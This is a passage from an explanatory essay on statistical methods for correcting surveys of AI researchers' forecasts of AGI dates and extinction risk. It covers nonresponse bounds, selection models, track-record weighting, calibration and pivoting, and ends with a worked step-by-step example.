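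The formula's main weakness is that nobody can calculate the correlation from the survey itself, because the data include only people who answered. Meng suggests using the correlation from similar surveys whose true answer later became known. Vaccination records and election results make that possible in other fields, but no later count will show what all AI researchers thought in 2023. For AI, the formula is useful mainly for testing how much different correlations would matter. It also doesn't help with other kinds of error, as the operators of one of the vaccination surveys objected in *Big data, big problems* (2021). In AI Impacts' surveys, changes of wording moved the forecast dates much further than any of the errors in the table would.

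### Bounds and selection models

The economist Charles Manski worked out how much a survey can establish without any assumptions about the people who did not answer, by counting them all on one side and then all on the other. Suppose 15% of researchers answer a survey, and 60% of those who answer think AGI will probably arrive by 2035. The true share could then be anywhere from 9%, if every non-respondent disagrees, to 94%, if they all agree.

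Limits this wide are of little use, and a median date is even less constrained, because when fewer than half of the people answer, the others could put the median anywhere. Worst-case bounds become informative only at high response rates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel invited 67 superforecasters and 60 took part, so the median for all 67 must lie between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the forecasts it received. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the AGI conference attendees answered, so the limits are about the 23rd and 77th percentiles.

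A mild assumption, that one side of a question was at most some fixed number of times as likely to answer as the other, narrows the range considerably. If people on one side were *r* times as likely to answer, dividing that side's odds in the sample by *r* gives its odds in the population. In the example, 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. If neither side was more than 1.5 times as likely to answer, the true share is between 50% and 69%. If the limit is threefold, it is between 33% and 82%. The reader has to choose the limit, but the choice is visible. The commenter on AI Impacts' 2023 survey had some evidence for 1.5, the largest difference in response rates between demographic groups.

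Selection models try to estimate how much people who answer differ from people who don't, instead of assuming a limit on that difference. In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed modelling people's decision to take part together with the answer they would give. This requires a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they think. Survey organisers can create one by randomly varying the payment they offer.

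Suppose 10% of people answer when the payment is small, and they expect to wait 15 years for AGI on average. With a large payment, 30% answer and the average is 18 years. The payment did not change anyone's opinion, so the extra people it brought in must expect later dates, 19.5 years on average. Heckman's model extends the pattern to everyone who still did not answer. If opinions and willingness to answer both follow normal distributions, then

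average answer = population average − *b* × selection intensity

The selection intensity is the multiplier that breeders use, and it is 1.76 when 10% of people take part and 1.16 when 30% do. The two averages differ by 3 years and the two intensities by 0.6, so *b* is about 3/0.6 = 5, and the population average is about 24 years.

That estimate depends heavily on the shape of the normal curve, because 70% of people did not answer at any price. It is also sensitive to chance. If the second average had been 17 years instead of 18, the estimate would have dropped from 24 years to 21. The method also requires that payment persuade people to answer. Katja Grace's offer of $100 did not, and money is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects a survey's premise, as Hubert Dreyfus did.

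### Weighting people by their track records

Past accuracy is a more direct guide if the aim is an accurate forecast rather than a faithful picture of opinion. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measure how much each person has improved the group's forecasts. They score the group's average on each resolved question with and without that person, then average the differences across the questions the person answered. The final forecast excludes everyone whose contribution is negative and weights the others by their contributions.

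Rewarding contribution is different from rewarding accuracy alone. Suppose three people give an event chances of 10%, 10% and 60%, and it happens. The group's average is 27%, for a squared error of 0.54. Without the third person, the average would be 10% and the error 0.81, so that person contributed 0.27. If all three say 10% and the event doesn't happen, everyone scores well on accuracy but contributes nothing.

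Budescu and Chen tested contribution weighting on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of them. It closed 28% of the gap between the simple average's score and a perfect score. Weighting people by their own past accuracy did worse than the simple average. On 90 new events, the contribution weights beat the simple average 71 times. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a geopolitical tournament that lasted several years.

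Weighting forecasters by how much they improved past forecasts assumes that the same people will improve future ones. This can fail even between closely related subjects. Among professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank, 41% improved the group's forecasts of either inflation or economic growth but not both. Weighting helped with inflation, but neither the simple average nor the weighted one beat a growth forecast that gave every range of outcomes the same probability.

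With AI forecasts, the weights may also reflect a tendency to predict early dates rather than skill, since one year of fast progress gives nearly everyone with that tendency a positive contribution. A group would need resolved questions from both fast and slow periods to tell the two apart.

### Correcting a group's past error

A simpler approach leaves the individual weights unchanged and shifts the whole group's forecast by its average past error. Bright Line Watch, a project that surveys political scientists about American democracy, does this for forecasts of events such as deadly political violence after an election. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared forecasts of 69 such events with the outcomes. The experts gave the events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% occurred.

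Little then fitted a smooth curve that converts the experts' median forecast into how often such events happened. A forecast of 70% becomes 41%, and 50% becomes 14%, while forecasts near 100% hardly change. Only one of the 40 events with medians below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with medians above 75%. The experts ranked the events well, and their main fault was being too pessimistic about those in the middle.

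| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 |
| Median of all experts, corrected | 0.10 |

The improvement is large, but Little does not report testing the curve on events that were not used to fit it, so the improvement may be smaller in practice. The size of the error also varied. In October 2024, the experts gave an average probability of 44%, but only 11% of the events happened. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) still applies a correction for pessimism and shows the corrected figures beside forecasts from Metaculus and AI systems.

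These experts are a useful parallel for AI because Little could compare their pessimism with both their knowledge of the subject and their outlook. Those who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic and did only slightly better than guessing. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, though they still overestimated the danger by almost 20 points.

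The same correction for an AI group would require dozens of resolved questions on which "yes" always meant faster progress. The existing evidence is mixed on whether to shift forecasts up or down. Metaculus users expected too many AI developments by mid-2021, which suggests lowering their forecasts. But respondents to the AI Digest survey expected too few increases in OpenAI's risk levels, which suggests raising theirs.

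### From benchmarks to AGI dates and extinction

Even a well-measured correction might apply only to the kind of question it was measured on. Most resolved AI questions concern benchmarks a year or so ahead, which people can forecast by extending a recent trend. In the AI Digest survey, people with early and late dates for HLMI forecast benchmarks about equally well. A correction based on benchmark accuracy would therefore adjust both groups' forecasts in much the same way and leave their disagreement about HLMI unchanged.

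The direction of the error can also reverse. Metaculus users' forecasts on technology questions were 25 points too high on average before ChatGPT and 8 points too low afterwards, so subtracting 25 points from the later ones would have left them 33 points too low. The error in German surveys of COVID-19 vaccination reversed within a year. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, seven of the eight surveys that began in the first half of 2021 underestimated the rate for adults under 60. Most of the later ones overestimated it, so a correction based on the early surveys would have made them less accurate.

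Measuring the error of long-range forecasts directly takes decades. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. The last of those questions could not resolve until 2022. A correction that took that long would probably come too late to help an AGI forecaster.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to correct. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes that people generally overestimate the probability of rare events, which is a reason to suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. But there is no set of comparable events that would show how much to lower them. Among 100 such events, one would expect about three to happen if the 3% from the 2022 tournament's AI experts was right, and fewer than one if the superforecasters' 0.38% was. The political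 scientists' forecasts of under 10% averaged 5%, and about 3% of those events occurred. The same ratio would reduce the AI experts' 3% to about 2%, but the political data don't show that this ratio holds for events that are both much rarer and unprecedented.

### Shared information

A group's average forecast can be wrong even when every member reasons well, because the average counts shared evidence once for each member. Three methods are meant to correct for how evidence is spread through a group.

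Extremising moves the group's average probability away from 50%. If two people start at even odds and each finds separate evidence that justifies 70%, someone with both pieces of evidence should say 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. Squaring the odds gives 84%. If both had read the same report, however, 70% would already be right. AI forecasters read many of the same reports, so extremising could repeat the mistake Alice made when she counted her friends' views as new evidence. Extremising also leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so a group's median date for AGI stays the same and any lean towards early or late dates remains.

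In the surprisingly popular method, people give their own answer and predict what others will say. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted and is selected. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

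Pivoting, which Palley and Soll introduced in 2019, applies a similar idea to numbers. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, explains the basic version and proposes a stronger one:

basic pivot = average forecast + (average forecast − average guess about others)

The stronger version doubles the amount in brackets.

Suppose a panel forecasts whether AI will reach some milestone by 2030. Everyone has read a public report that supports a 30% chance. Half the members have also run their own tests, which give an average of 55%. Each of them gives their own test four fifths of the weight and the report one fifth, so their forecasts average 50%. The other half forecast 30%, which brings the panel's average to 40%. If the panel is large, the separate tests together far outweigh the one report, so the best estimate is about 55%.

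Members who have seen only the report guess that the others will average 30%. Those with tests guess about 38%, since they know that half of the panel has no tests and that other people's results may differ from their own. The average guess is 34%, and the methods give these results:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 40% |
| Extremising (squared odds) | 31% |
| Basic pivot | 46% |
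| Stronger pivot | 52% |
| Best estimate from all the evidence | 55% |

Extremising moves the forecast in the wrong direction because the average is below 50%. The surprisingly popular method would do better. If 25% of members vote that the milestone is more likely than not, and the panel had predicted that only 15% would, the method selects "yes" even though most members voted "no".

Rilling compared methods on 12 data sets, and the stronger pivot beat the simple average on all of them. The data sets covered the calories in meals, grocery prices, coin flips, basketball games and general knowledge. None involved long-range forecasts or people who had joined because of what they believed.

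Methods that use people's guesses about others' forecasts treat a gap between those guesses and their own forecasts as a sign of extra knowledge. Someone who leans toward early dates and knows that this is unusual produces the same gap. In Caviola and Saad's survey on digital minds, the basic pivot raises the AI specialists' forecast from 50% to 68%, because they had guessed that their group would say 32%. It lowers the professional forecasters' from 15% to zero, because they had guessed 30%. The difference between the two groups grows from 35 points to 68, so at least one of them has moved away from the truth, and we can't tell which from the calculation. Prelec and colleagues also caution that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

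### A procedure for readers

No method deals with every problem, but a reader can combine the simpler methods in an ordinary calculation. Suppose a survey asks 3,000 AI researchers for the probability of AGI by the end of 2035. Only 300 answer, and the published average is 53%.

1. **Check the question.** Read the definition and make sure that the headline reports what the organisers asked. If a second forecast uses another definition or asks for a year instead of a probability, don't attribute the difference to who answered. In this example, all the forecasts use the same definition and ask for a probability.

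2. **Reweight by what is known.** The 300 consist of 200 company staff, who average 60%, and 100 academics, who average 40%. The survey went to 1,000 company staff and 2,000 academics. Giving the academics twice the weight of the company staff lowers the average from 53% to 47%.

3. **Allow for disposition.** Try a correlation of 0.05 between answering and expecting AGI early or late. Suppose that opinions in each profession have a standard deviation of 30 points. A fifth of the company staff answered, so Meng's formula gives an error of 0.05 × 2 × 30 = 3 points. Only a twentieth of the academics did, which gives 0.05 × 4.4 × 30 = 6.5 points. With the academics counted twice, the error is about 5 points in either direction, so the average for all 3,000 is probably between 41% and 52%.

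4. **Look up the group's record.** Count only questions whose deadlines have passed. The respondents had earlier forecast 40 one-year milestones and expected 14 to happen, but 18 did. This gives no support to the suspicion that they expect too much, so there is no reason to favour the bottom of the range. It doesn't justify adding 10 points to a forecast for 2035 either, because the error may not carry over.

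5. **Find a group that people joined for other reasons.** A panel of generalists with good records in geopolitics gives 25%. They expected only nine of the same 40 milestones, so their record on AI is worse. Giving the researchers twice as much weight as the generalists produces (2 × 47% + 25%) ÷ 3 = 40%. The two-to-one weighting is a judgement, and the next step but one tests how much it matters.

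6. **Count shared sources once.** A newspaper reports that a forecasting site agrees with the survey, at 50%. The site's users mostly cite the survey as their reason, so their agreement adds almost nothing and the estimate stays at 40%.

7. **Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices.** Taking the bottom of the researchers' range and giving both groups equal weight produces 33%. Taking the top of the range and ignoring the generalists produces 52%. The reader should therefore replace the published 53% with about 40%, and treat anything from a third to a half as defensible.
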